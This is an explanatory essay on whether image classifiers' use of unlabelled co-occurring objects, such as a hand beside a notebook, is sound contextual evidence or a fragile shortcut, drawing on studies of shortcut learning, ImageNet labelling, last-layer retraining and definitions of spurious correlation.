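# Whether a vision model's reliance on unlabelled co-occurring objects is useful context or a dangerous dependence

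## The hand and the notebook: what is in dispute

An image classifier is a program that gives a photograph a score for each category on a fixed list. Researchers train it on photographs that people have already sorted into those categories, and the trained program, or model, often responds to objects outside those categories too. A classifier trained to recognise notebooks, for example, may give "notebook" a higher score when a hand is in view. Nobody labelled the hands, but people hold notebooks and write in them, so the two often appear in the same picture. Computer vision researchers describe this response either as a sensible use of context or as a dependence that causes errors when a hand or a notebook appears without the other.

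The notebook in this example is a paper one. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that researchers most often use to train and compare classifiers, has a notebook class, but its *browse synsets* page lists the class as "notebook, notebook computer". The hand and the paper notebook are therefore an illustration, not a reported finding. Researchers have reported similar cases. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), four ImageNet-trained classifiers labelled web photographs of bird feeders as hummingbirds, although the photographs contained no hummingbirds.

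### What the classifier receives and returns

The classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers that give the colour at each point. It turns the grid into one score per class, usually scaled so that the scores add up to 1, and the class with the highest score is its answer. With this scaling, anything that raises the score for "notebook" lowers the combined score of the other classes.

A label is the class name attached to a training photograph. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet*, each of the 1,281,167 training examples in the commonly used version pairs one image with one whole number. The card's sample entry is an image of 384 by 512 pixels with the number 23, which stands for "vulture". The entry does not include the vulture's position, how much of the frame it fills, or what else is in the photograph. Similarly, the label "notebook" applies to the whole photograph,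 including the hand and the desk, and the model gets no indication of which part is the notebook.

### Which objects are unlabelled

In a hypothetical photograph, a hand and a ballpoint pen rest on an open notebook on a desk. The label set, or list of available classes, is ImageNet's thousand plus one for paper notebooks. The hand is unlabelled because ImageNet has no class for hands, although it has classes for ballpoint pens, desks and coffee mugs. The pen is also unlabelled, because the annotator could give only one label and gave it to the notebook.

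A hand and a pen can affect the answer differently. The model has no "hand" score, so a hand can change the answer only by changing the scores of other classes, whereas a pen has its own score and can replace "notebook" as the answer. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) documents the pen's kind of effect in ImageNet's "car wheel" class, where the neighbouring object is the rest of the car. Models were on average 54.2% less accurate on the car-wheel images in which the car body was most prominent than on those in which it was least prominent. The car body is evidence for ImageNet's many car classes, so a model that answers with one of them has arguably described the picture correctly, even though its answer is marked wrong.

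Unlabelled objects like the pen are common enough to matter. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) takes 6,622 images that have more than one label in a later, fuller annotation and extracts 1,019 pairs of co-occurring classes from them. (An image can also have two labels because two classes overlap, as ImageNet's "laptop" and "notebook computer" do.) Datasets made for object detection, the task of locating every object in an image, label more objects per photograph but have fewer categories. COCO, a standard one, has 80, and objects outside those 80 remain unlabelled however carefully the annotators work.

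### Co-occurrence, context and shortcuts

Here, two objects co-occur when they appear in the same images more often than chance would produce. If 10% of the photographs in a collection show a notebook and 20% show a hand, chance alone would put both in about 2% of them. If 8% show both, the two appear together four times as often as expected by chance. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for every pair of categories in 117,266 COCO photographs. Toasters appear with microwaves much more often than chance would produce and with cars much less often, and no photograph in the set contains both a toaster and a giraffe.

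Some of these patterns come from the world and some from how people assemble collections. *FOCUS* (Kattakinda and Feizi, 2022) gives an example of each. Ships seldom sit on grass, so a web search for "ship" seldom returns one that does. Seaplanes on water are not especially rare, but ImageNet has few or no planes on water because its two aeroplane classes are "warplane" and "airliner". Both could apply to the notebook. People usually have their hands on a notebook when it is open. But if the collector searched for "person writing in notebook", the search alone would have excluded closed notebooks on shop shelves.

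The hand is part of the notebook's context, which here means everything in the image outside the target object, the object that the label names. *Context in object detection* (Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider definition that includes the time, the place and even non-visual information. *Position* (Tomaszewska and Biecek, 2024) distinguishes the mere presence of two objects together from how they are arranged in space. A person wearing a stethoscope is probably a doctor, and a person touched by the end of one is probably a patient. Similarly, a hand pressing a pen to a flat surface is better evidence of a notebook than a hand somewhere in the frame, and a model might have learned to rely on either.

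A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the usual test data but fails when conditions change. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), whose best-known example is a network that classifies cows well on grassland but fails on cows elsewhere, because it relies on grass to identify them. The rule "if there is a hand, answer notebook" would be a shortcut too. The change in conditions is called a distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train the model and the data it is later used on. One would occur if a classifier trained on pictures of people writing were used in a stationery warehouse, where notebooks lie on shelves with nobody near them, or in a café, where most of the hands are holding cups.

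### What people do with context

Human vision also uses neighbouring objects, which is a large part of why the favourable view of the hand is plausible. Peelen (2025) points out in *The Neural Basis of Visual Search in Scene Context* that a person looking for a toothbrush does well to find the sink first, because the sink is bigger and toothbrushes are usually near it. Context also helps people identify objects, most of all when the object itself provides little visual information.

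Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, measured how strongly the benefit of context depends on an object's size. They showed volunteers a photograph for a fifth of a second and asked them to name a marked object in one word. With the surroundings removed, people named 14% of the smallest objects correctly and 67% of the largest. Restoring the full scene multiplied accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest objects, but only by 1.1 for the largest. Moderately blurring the surroundings did not reduce the benefit. Degrading the object has a similar effect to shrinking it. Wischnewski and Peelen (2021), in *Causal neural mechanisms of context-based object recognition*, describe earlier experiments in which people recognised degraded objects more than 70% of the time within their scenes and 37% without them.

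Context can mislead people too. In *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects* (Markov and Võ, 2025), volunteers briefly saw an object in a scene and then reported a detail of its state, such as how far open a laptop was. Compared with a neutral background, an unsuitable scene made the reports less accurate, while a suitable one did not measurably improve them. The effects were small, and the task required finer detail than naming the object. *When Pigs Fly* (2021) found a similar effect for naming. People were slightly worse at naming a small object when a scene showed it defying gravity than when there was no scene.

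These findings support using the hand when the notebook is distant, blurred or mostly under the hand, but not using it however clearly the notebook is visible. Kattakinda and Feizi make a similar point. They argue that people do not consult the surroundings if the object alone is clear enough, whereas current models use context indiscriminately.

### Two readings of the same score

If the "notebook" score does rise when a hand comes into view, the favourable reading is that the model has learned a true fact about the world and uses it. A pale rectangle under a writing hand is more likely to be a notebook than one on a bathroom wall. The photographs in which the hand is available as a clue are also those in which it is most likely to cover the notebook. A model that ignored the hand would lose useful information, and ignoring context can cause errors too. *When does dough become a bagel?*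 (2022), which analyses the errors that strong ImageNet models still make, has a category called "lack of context" for answers that do not fit the scene as a whole.

The same analysis has a category for "over-reliance on context", where the surroundings suggest a class that is not in the picture. The unfavourable reading is that the model relies on the hand in this way, detecting it partly or wholly in place of the notebook. It would then answer "notebook" for a hand holding a paperback and miss a notebook lying alone on a shelf. The hummingbird feeder shows the first kind of error in a real classifier. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* describes another case, in which a ski mask and a mountain background led a model to answer "ski" for a photograph with no skis. Models that accept both images and text make this mistake too. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) gives the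 example of a model that takes a person walking with ski poles to be skiing.

Both sides can accept that hands and notebooks often appear together and that the score rises. They disagree about what the model does with a clear notebook and no hand, or with a hand and no notebook, and about how often such pictures will come up. (Authors also disagree about when to call a link like this a "spurious correlation", which is partly a dispute about words.) Both views can be true of the same model if it uses the hand well in most photographs and relies on it too heavily in a few. The question still applies despite progress in the field. Gairola and colleagues call context a powerful cue for recognition, but they also found that current models of five different types score 5 to 11 percentage points lower when objects appear alongside things they aren't usually seen with.

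### Why ordinary test accuracy does not settle it

The question is hard to settle by checking how often the model is right. Researchers normally check this on photographs held back from training, often by splitting one collection at random. A random split puts the same pairings in both sets, so if hands accompany notebooks in the training photographs, they accompany them in the test photographs too.

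An invented example shows how much this can hide. Half the photographs in a collection show a notebook and half show some other piece of stationery. In one photograph out of ten, the item is too blurred or covered to identify, and a rule that uses only the item is right by chance on about half of those. A hand appears in every notebook photograph and in no others. The table gives the accuracy of three rules on the usual test photographs and on two altered sets.

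| Rule | Usual test photographs | Hands in half the pictures of each item | Hands only with the other stationery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the item, ignore hands | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Look only for a hand | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Judge the item, use the hand if the item is unclear | 100% | 95% | 90% |

On the usual photographs, the rule based only on hands scores the same as the rule that uses hands sensibly, and both beat the rule that ignores hands. Only the altered sets separate the two tied rules. The problem remains when the link between hand and notebook is imperfect, as it would be in practice. If looking only for a hand gave the right answer in 95% of the usual photographs, it would score the same as ignoring hands.

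Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the point by training a real but very simple network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned location rather than shape. Shape, location or the number of white pixels would each have been enough to classify the original images, so no test on images like them could have shown which rule the network was using. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), ordinary training does nothing to stop a model from relying on such a cue alone.

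A high test score is still good evidence of how the classifier will do on photographs like those in the test. Someone who will only show it people writing at desks can mostly trust the score, whichever rule it learned. Anyone else needs a test that includes notebooks without hands and hands without notebooks, and few of either turn up in ordinary data collection. Kattakinda and Feizi had to search for unusual combinations by name, with queries like "bird indoors", to assemble their roughly 21,000 photographs of familiar objects in common and uncommon settings.

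## How training turns a neighbouring object into evidence for a label

A classifier starts with near-random weights, the adjustable numbers that turn a photograph into scores. The training program runs a batch of labelled photographs through it, measures how far the scores are from the labels, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. A weight that responds to hands grows because raising it reduced the error, and so does a weight that responds to ruled paper.

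### What the loss measures

Researchers call the measure of error the loss, and for classifiers they normally use the cross-entropy loss. The training program treats the scaled scores as probabilities, and the loss for one photograph is:

loss = −log(probability of the labelled class)

A photograph labelled "notebook" has a loss of 0.69 if the model gives "notebook" a probability of 0.5, and a loss of 0.01 if the probability is 0.99. Neither the label nor the loss formula specifies where the notebook is, so the loss is the same whether the model bases its 0.99 on the page or on the hand.

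Suppose a model uses two features to separate notebooks (y = +1) from other stationery (y = −1). P measures how much the picture looks like a page, and H measures how much it looks like a hand. Their weights are u and v.

score = uP + vH

loss = log(1 + e^(−y × score))

This is the cross-entropy loss again, written for two classes. Its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes, is:

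- for the page weight u: −(1 − q) × y × P
- for the hand weight v: −(1 − q) × y × H

Here q is the probability the model currently gives to the right answer, and training moves each weight in the direction opposite to its gradient. The two expressions have the same form, and neither identifies P as the notebook's feature. A weight grows quickly if its feature is large and usually has the same sign as the label. Growth slows as q approaches 1, because a photograph the model already gets right with confidence contributes almost nothing to the gradient.

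### How a less reliable feature gets ahead

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied a model of this kind in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, and their numbers fit the notebook example. The page feature is always +1 for a notebook and −1 for anything else. The hand feature has the correct sign in only 90% of the photographs, but it is B times as large.

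If both weights start at zero, q is one half for every photograph. The average gradient then has a size of 0.5 for the page and 0.4 × B for the hand. With B = 1, the page weight grows faster, as it should. With B = 10, the value Puli and colleagues used, the hand weight grows eight times as fast. The hand feature is also ten times as large, so after one step it adds eighty times as much to the score as the page, and the model misclassifies a notebook without a hand. A theorem in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) rests on much the same comparison. Early in training, a network learns the shortcut faster than the object's own feature if the shortcut is stronger, after discounting for the cases in which it points to the wrong label.

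With only two features, further training would correct the mistake. Photographs in which the hand agrees with the label would soon have a q close to 1 and stop affecting the weights. The exceptions would keep pushing v down and u up until the model classified every photograph by the page. But real networks have many other features that they can use to fit the exceptions. Puli and colleagues added 298 features of pure noise and trained a linear model on 1,000 examples. It classified all the training examples correctly, but fewer than 40% of the examples in a test set where the shortcut was usually wrong. The model had used the shortcut for most of the training examples and memorised the noise in the rest. Its test accuracy was still below chance after 50,000 passes through the training data.

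Puli and colleagues trace this to gradient training. Many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and training tends towards the smallest weights that still keep every example a fixed distance from the boundary between the classes. This favours large features, which need only small weights. They proved that such a solution depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature if the shortcut is large enough, the exceptions are few enough and there is enough noise to memorise. In their data the shortcut added no information, because the perfect feature already determined every label. A model's reliance on hands therefore does not by itself show that the hands provided information it needed.

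### Predictiveness and ease of learning

Real notebooks are sometimes blurred or covered, so even the best possible classifier would give the hand some weight. We need to measure how much more weight a trained model gives it than that classifier would.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) measured how much more trained networks rely on a shortcut feature than the statistically optimal classifier does. They generated data with a core feature, which stands for the object itself and indicated the right class 90% of the time, and a shortcut feature that was no more predictive. They varied how easily a network could extract the shortcut, which they call its availability, for instance by making the feature larger. When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the difference in availability was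 large enough, networks relied more on the shortcut even though it was less predictive. Deeper networks showed a larger excess over the optimal classifier.

The result also held for pictures containing a circle and a square whose colours predicted the class. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too heavily on whichever shape covered more pixels. Hermann and colleagues then used Waterbirds, a dataset that combines photographs of land birds and water birds with land and water backgrounds. As they made the background more predictive in training, the network's accuracy on birds with the unusual background fell far more than the optimal classifier's. Shrinking the background or removing its colour raised accuracy on those birds again.

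A writing hand may well cover more of the frame than the visible part of the page, and hands probably look more alike across photographs than notebook covers do. If so, these experiments suggest that a classifier will rely on the hand more than is justified by how well hands predict notebooks. They also suggest that it would over-rely much less on an inconspicuous object such as a paper clip, even if paper clips predicted notebooks just as well.

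Hermann and colleagues found that linear models had almost no excess reliance, which seems to conflict with the previous account, since the linear model of Puli and colleagues failed badly. The difference probably lies in the data. Hermann and colleagues used classes that overlap, so a single setting of the weights has the lowest loss, and a linear model can offset a large feature with a small weight. In the experiment by Puli and colleagues, many settings fit the training data perfectly, and the size of the features affects which setting training reaches. Predictiveness and availability are also not fully independent. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the label.

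### Why simple features come first

A feature can also be easy to learn because it is simple. In 2020 Shah and colleagues joined images of handwritten digits to photographs of vehicles, always pairing a 0 with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to give the label. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that the trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and swapping the vehicle did not change their answers. Larger networks did the same. Researchers call this tendency to rely on the simpler feature simplicity bias.

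LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, worked out how a small network comes to rely on a shortcut. In their problem, the correct label depends on whether two inputs are the same or different, so neither input predicts the label alone. A third input, the shortcut, usually matches the label by itself. Recognising a notebook is arguably more like comparing the two inputs, since a pale rectangle is a notebook only if it also has a binding or ruled lines.

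They proved that the shortcut's weight grows exponentially from early in training. Once the network answers the usual examples correctly, the factor 1 − q becomes small for them, and the combined feature almost stops growing. If exceptions are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% on the usual examples and 0% on the exceptions, even though the same amount of data would have been enough to learn the correct rule without the shortcut.

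When exceptions were more common, the network in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations also learned the correct rule, later and in separate neurons, but it kept the shortcut. *Complexity Matters* (2024) had already shown this separation and the shortcut's persistence in experiments. Whether the shortcut persists may depend on the training method. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, the method LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed, kept the spurious feature. Networks trained with Adam, a widely used variant that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, learned the spurious feature early and then mostly lost it in favour of the core feature.

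The amount of data also affects which cues a model learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest combined description of a rule and the labels given that rule. "Hand means notebook" is a short rule, but every exception lengthens the description of the labels. With enough data, the exceptions add more length than a more accurate but longer rule would. More data therefore leads a model to abandon crude shortcuts, but by the same logic it can also lead the model to learn complicated and unreliable cues from the surroundings. A larger dataset might teach a classifier to ignore hands in general but respond to a hand in a writing grip.

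A correlation with context does not always harm what a model learns about an object. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained a small network to recognise squares, ovals and hearts, and made squares more common on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. They then tested it on images in which position and shape were unrelated. A strong correlation in training lowered accuracy towards chance, but a weak one made the network more accurate than no correlation did. They conjecture that the extra signal made training easier. One small network and three artificial shapes are limited evidence, but the result fits the view that the hand is useful context better than any other result in this group of experiments.

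### How labelling adds to the effect

An ImageNet label depends on how the photograph was found as well as on what it shows, and the objects around the target can help predict how it was found.

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how ImageNet's images were labelled. ImageNet's creators searched the web for each class by name, so the search query fixed the proposed label before anyone looked at the picture. Annotators then saw a grid of candidates for one class and selected those that contained the object, with instructions to ignore clutter. They never chose between classes and did not know what the other classes were. A photograph of a pen on a notebook therefore gets the label "notebook" if it came from a search for notebooks and "ballpoint pen" if it came from a search for pens.

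With many classes, the gradient of the loss with respect to each class's score is the model's current probability for that class, minus 1 if the class is the label. If a photograph is labelled "notebook", training therefore lowers its "ballpoint pen" score even when a pen is plainly visible. To reduce the loss on photographs from both labels, the model has to use something that distinguishes the results of one search from those of the other. This could be a hand, if hands appear more often in one set.

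In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues tested whether models had learned patterns of this kind. They collected new labels, called ReaL, for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which researchers use for testing. They kept the original label when all six models in a group agreed with it. People re-examined the other 24,889 images and could accept several labels for each. About 29% of the re-annotated images contained several objects or belonged to a category with synonymous labels, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

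That figure applies to the images on which models disagreed, so the share in the whole set is lower. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) estimates it at around 16% using the same labels. The estimate depends heavily on how thoroughly annotators look. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-annotated the validation set from scratch and found that 33.3% of the images had more than one valid label. They also judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong.

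Beyer and colleagues then compared real models with a hypothetical "oracle" that picks at random from an image's valid labels. If the original choice among valid labels had been arbitrary, no model could have beaten the oracle on average, but the best models did. In the "desktop computer" class, where more than three quarters of the images also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, the oracle would match the original label 29.9% of the time, while two of the top models matched it 71.1% of the time. Beyer and colleagues concluded that a significant part of the progress on ImageNet had come from learning the biases of its labelling procedure.

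A model could also beat the oracle, which picks at random among the objects in an image, by naming the most prominent object, if that is usually the one the label names. Tsipras and colleagues have evidence that this does not fully explain the models' advantage. They asked people to name the main object in each of 2,156 ImageNet images that contained several. For 650 of them, most people chose something other than the ImageNet label. Models still gave the ImageNet label for those images much more often than a random choice among the objects would have.

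Tsipras and colleagues give the example of the pickelhaube, a spiked German helmet that often appears in photographs where the military uniform is more prominent. Uniforms are common in the images labelled "pickelhaube", but pickelhaubes are not common in those labelled "military uniform". A model can use that imbalance to choose "pickelhaube", and they think models probably do. This kind of reliance on context is the hardest to defend, because an imbalance between two sets of search results need not hold anywhere else, whereas hands accompany notebooks outside datasets too.

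### Whether the notebook's own features are lost

A classifier that misses a notebook lying alone on a shelf may never have learned what notebooks look like, or it may have learned this but given more weight to the hand that usually appears with them. Retraining only the last layer of the network can help distinguish these cases. The earlier layers turn the photograph into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to produce the class scores. Researchers can freeze the earlier layers and train a new last layer on photographs in which context no longer predicts the label. If accuracy recovers on unusual photographs like the one of the notebook, the features already contained the information about the object.

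In the Waterbirds dataset, only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird on the unusual background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, retrained the last layer of a Waterbirds model on a small set with equal numbers of each of the four combinations of bird and background. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each combination was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background had helped the model classify the usual images.

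In a second test, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on images in which every bird appeared against its usual background. The network scored 38.4% on its worst combination of bird and background. When they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey, the same network scored 94% without retraining. It had learned to recognise the birds even though it had never seen one against an unusual background.

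These networks had already been trained on ImageNet, so they may have learned something about birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pairs of images like those of Shah and colleagues. When the digit in the top half always matched the label, the networks scored 0% on mismatched pairs. A new last layer could still identify the bottom half with high accuracy when that half showed another digit or a piece of clothing. Accuracy was lower when it showed a car or truck, which is far more complex than a digit. Even then, the networks may retain some information about the vehicle. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* examines the strongest components of a network and finds that networks do respond to the vehicle half.

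In most of these networks, then, the object's own features are outweighed rather than lost, though later studies have qualified this. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, 2023) applied last-layer retraining to medical data and found that the models remained susceptible to spurious features, although accuracy on the worst group could improve. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, 2025) showed that the benefit comes mainly from the balance of the new data. A new last layer trained on data with the original imbalance was no better than the old one. The notebook classifier may therefore have learned the page features already, but getting it to rely on them takes retraining with photographs of notebooks without hands.

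Some information does disappear before the last layer. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) trained new classifiers on features from earlier layers. On coloured digits whose colour is misleading at test time, this gave a ResNet an accuracy 16.8 percentage points higher than retraining the last layer did. The gain was only 1.1 points for a vision transformer, a newer type of network.

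The object's features can also be hard to separate from its context. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) replaced either the object or the shortcut in an image and measured how much the output changed. The object accounted for 69.9% of the influence before they retrained the last layer and 81.6% afterwards, compared with 95.6% in a network trained on data without the shortcut. They attribute most of the shortfall to a step just before the last layer that averages each feature over the whole image, which blends the object with its surroundings.

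## When a neighbouring object is good evidence

A model trained to recognise notebooks learns to give some weight to a hand in the image, and often gives it too much. The right weight depends on how often hands appear with notebooks and how often they appear without them. Knowing both frequencies is enough to calculate that weight and to work out when it stops being right.

### What a hand adds to the evidence

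Suppose, using invented numbers, that notebooks appear in 10% of the images a classifier receives, and that hands appear in 60% of the images with a notebook and 12% of the images without one. Out of 1,000 images, 100 contain a notebook, and 60 of those also show a hand. Of the 900 images without a notebook, 108 show a hand. That makes 168 images with a hand, of which 60 contain a notebook. Seeing a hand therefore raises the probability of a notebook from 10% to about 36%, but most images with a hand still have no notebook.

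The hand appears five times as often when a notebook is present as when it is absent. This number is its likelihood ratio. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

odds after seeing the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Before anyone looks at the image, the odds of a notebook are 1 to 9. Seeing a hand in the image raises the odds to 5 to 9, which is a probability of 5/14, or about 0.36, as before.

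The page's appearance is also evidence. Suppose a blurred page has a ratio of 4, and a fairly clear one, with some ruled lines visible, has a ratio of 15. If the hand's presence is unrelated to the page's appearance, both among images with a notebook and among images without one, we can multiply the page's ratio by the hand's. A missing hand is evidence against a notebook, with a ratio of 0.45, because 40% of images with a notebook lack a hand, compared with 88% of images without a notebook.

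| Evidence | Combined ratio | Probability of a notebook |
|---|---|---|
| A hand alone | 5 | 0.36 |
| A blurred page, ignoring hands | 4 | 0.31 |
| A blurred page and a hand | 20 | 0.69 |
| A fairly clear page, ignoring hands | 15 | 0.63 |
| A fairly clear page and no hand | 6.8 | 0.43 |

Neither a blurred page nor a hand alone makes a notebook more likely than not, but the two together do. The argument for treating the hand as useful context rests on cases like this. In the last row, a program that answers "notebook" when the probability is above one half would accept a fairly clear page if it ignored hands, but reject the same page if it took the absence of a hand into account. Rejecting it is the right choice in this collection, since 57% of such images contain no notebook. The drawback is that the program would miss the notebooks in the other 43%.

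The hand matters much less when the page is sharp. If a sharp, uncovered page has a ratio of 1,000, the probability is 0.99 for a program that ignores hands and 0.98 for one that takes the missing hand into account. A program that weighs both clues correctly therefore behaves much like Zhang and colleagues' volunteers, who gained a lot from context when the object was small and very little when it was large. A classifier that misses a sharp notebook on an empty shelf must be getting too little from the page or giving too much weight to the hand for this collection.

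In practice, the page and the hand are probably not independent, because hands also hold paperbacks and menus, which look like notebooks when blurred. Suppose something like a blurred page appears in 40% of notebook images, with or without a hand, and in 10% of other images overall, but in 25% of the other images that show a hand. Once a hand is in view, the ratio for the blurred page falls from 4 to 1.6. The combined ratio is then 8 and the probability is 0.47. A model that multiplies the two original ratios counts some of the evidence twice and gets 0.69.

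### The same weight in another setting

A likelihood ratio can differ from one collection of images to another. Suppose the training images without notebooks came mostly from searches for staplers and paper clips, and only 2% of them show a hand. The hand's ratio in training is then 30, and a model that has learned its training data correctly gives a 0.77 probability of a notebook from a hand alone. But if 12% of the images without notebooks show a hand where the model is used, the correct probability there is still 0.36.

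In a café, hands might be equally common in images with and without notebooks. The true ratio is then 1, and a blurred page should give 0.31 whether or not there is a hand. A model that still uses a ratio of 5 gives 0.69 for the blurred page when there is a hand. When there is no hand, its output is too low, at 0.43 for a fairly clear page that should give 0.63.

The same weight can therefore be right in one place and wrong in another. Examining the model alone is not enough to tell which, because the answer also depends on how often hands appear with and without notebooks where the model is used.

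*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) argues that discarding every feature whose link to the label varies between settings wastes information. Its example is a set of coloured digits that a classifier has to sort into 0–4 and 5–9. The shape of the digit indicates the right label 75% of the time in every setting. In training, colour is a better clue than shape, but the link between colour and label changes from one test set to another. A classifier that uses only shape cannot exceed 75% accuracy in any setting. One that also used colour, and knew how it was linked to the label in each test set, could do better. This holds even where the link had reversed, because the classifier could read each colour as a sign of the opposite label.

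The paper also proves that a program can learn the new link without any labels from the new setting. The program predicts provisional labels from the stable feature alone, corrects for their errors, and uses them to learn how the unstable feature now relates to the label. In the café, it would sort a large batch of photographs by the page alone, find hands equally common in both groups, and stop counting hands as evidence. The proof assumes that the two features are independent given the label, so the blurred paperbacks would be a problem here too.

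### Why hands and notebooks appear together

Hands and notebooks appear together largely because people write. Someone who sits down to write brings both into view:

someone is writing → a hand is in the image

someone is writing → a notebook is in the image → the label is "notebook"

Writing is a confounder, a common cause of the hand and the notebook, which do not cause each other. Pasting a hand into a photograph of an empty desk does not put a notebook on the desk. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, has a similar diagram for land birds and water birds. A bird's appearance and abilities determine both where it usually lives and which of the two groups it belongs to, so the background correlates with the label without causing it.

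Part of a correlation can also come from how people collected the images. In the stapler example, the ratio is 5 in the world, and the collector's searches multiply it by 6 to give 30.

The diagram also shows why the hand stops being useful in a warehouse or a café. The hand indicates a notebook only because writing involves both.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses restaurant reviews to explain why links like this tend not to hold in new settings. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. A different group of reviewers could easily dislike pizza, but is unlikely to use "amazing" as a criticism. Eisenstein draws on the idea that a new setting usually changes how often things occur and seldom changes what they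 are. People hold notebooks more often in a library than in a warehouse, but the ruled lines and binding look much the same in both.

This tendency has exceptions. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) gives the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon affects both the range of the tide and the brightness of the night, and neither affects the other. A model could still predict changes in the tide fairly well from the brightness of the night, and the link is unlikely to break. Causal links can also be fragile. When a notebook on a desk leads someone to pick it up, the notebook causes the hand to appear, but that link also fails in the warehouse.

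The word "causal" can mislead here, because the page pixels do not cause the notebook either. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) models an image as the effect of several things that a label could name, which can cause one another, and of unobserved factors. In this model, the notebook and the hand help to produce the image. But replacing the notebook changes both the page pixels and the correct label, while removing the hand changes only the hand pixels.

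### What researchers mean by "spurious"

Researchers call many of these links spurious, but they disagree about what makes them so. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine learning papers on spurious correlations and recorded one or more reasons each gave for objecting to a correlation. In statistics, a spurious correlation is usually defined as one that is not causal, but only 12 of the papers relied on that definition. Other reasons were that the correlation does not hold in new data (126 papers), that it is irrelevant to the task (104), that it may cause harm, including to social groups (80), and that it leads the model to use cues a person would not use (53). Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation is spurious depends on what the researcher expects of the model as well as on the data.

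These objections often apply together. Bell and Wang describe a model meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays that had instead learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Technicians at different hospitals place it slightly differently, so its position revealed where the X-ray was taken. The token has nothing to do with lungs, its link with the disease might not hold at another hospital, no doctor would use it, and relying on it could harm patients. The hand is a harder case because only some of the objections apply to it.

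If a cue is spurious whenever it is not causal, then the hand is spurious, even in a collection where using it makes every answer more accurate. This criterion gives a reason to expect trouble when the setting changes, but it does not indicate whether the setting will change or whether the link will survive the change, as the link with moonlight does.

**Unstable across settings.** *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) calls a correlation spurious if we do not expect it to hold in future as it did in the past. Its example is the link between cows and green backgrounds, which is strong but varies between datasets. This definition is the closest to what the calculation showed, since the hand is acceptable evidence if the ratio will stay near 5 and spurious otherwise.

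Bell and Wang reply that no correlation holds in every possible setting and that papers rarely specify which settings they mean. A correlation may hold in the next city but not on another continent. The formal version of the criterion can also exclude too much. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* counts a feature as stable only if the probability of the label given that feature is the same in every setting. If notebooks rose from 10% of images to 50%, the probability of a notebook given a blurred page would rise from 0.31 to 0.80. The blurred page would then count as unstable, even though notebooks looked the same as before.

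*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls a correlation between a feature and the label spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends on the task. A hand beside a notebook is irrelevant if the task is to recognise notebooks by their appearance, but essential if the task is to find people taking notes. In the second task, a notebook lying on a shelf is a distraction.

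*The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), another survey, instead defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. A hand with a ratio of 5 does predict notebooks in the ordinary statistical sense, so the definition covers the hand only if "non-predictive" means something closer to "irrelevant". *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* argues against using the strength of a correlation to decide whether it is spurious, since even a perfect correlation can be.

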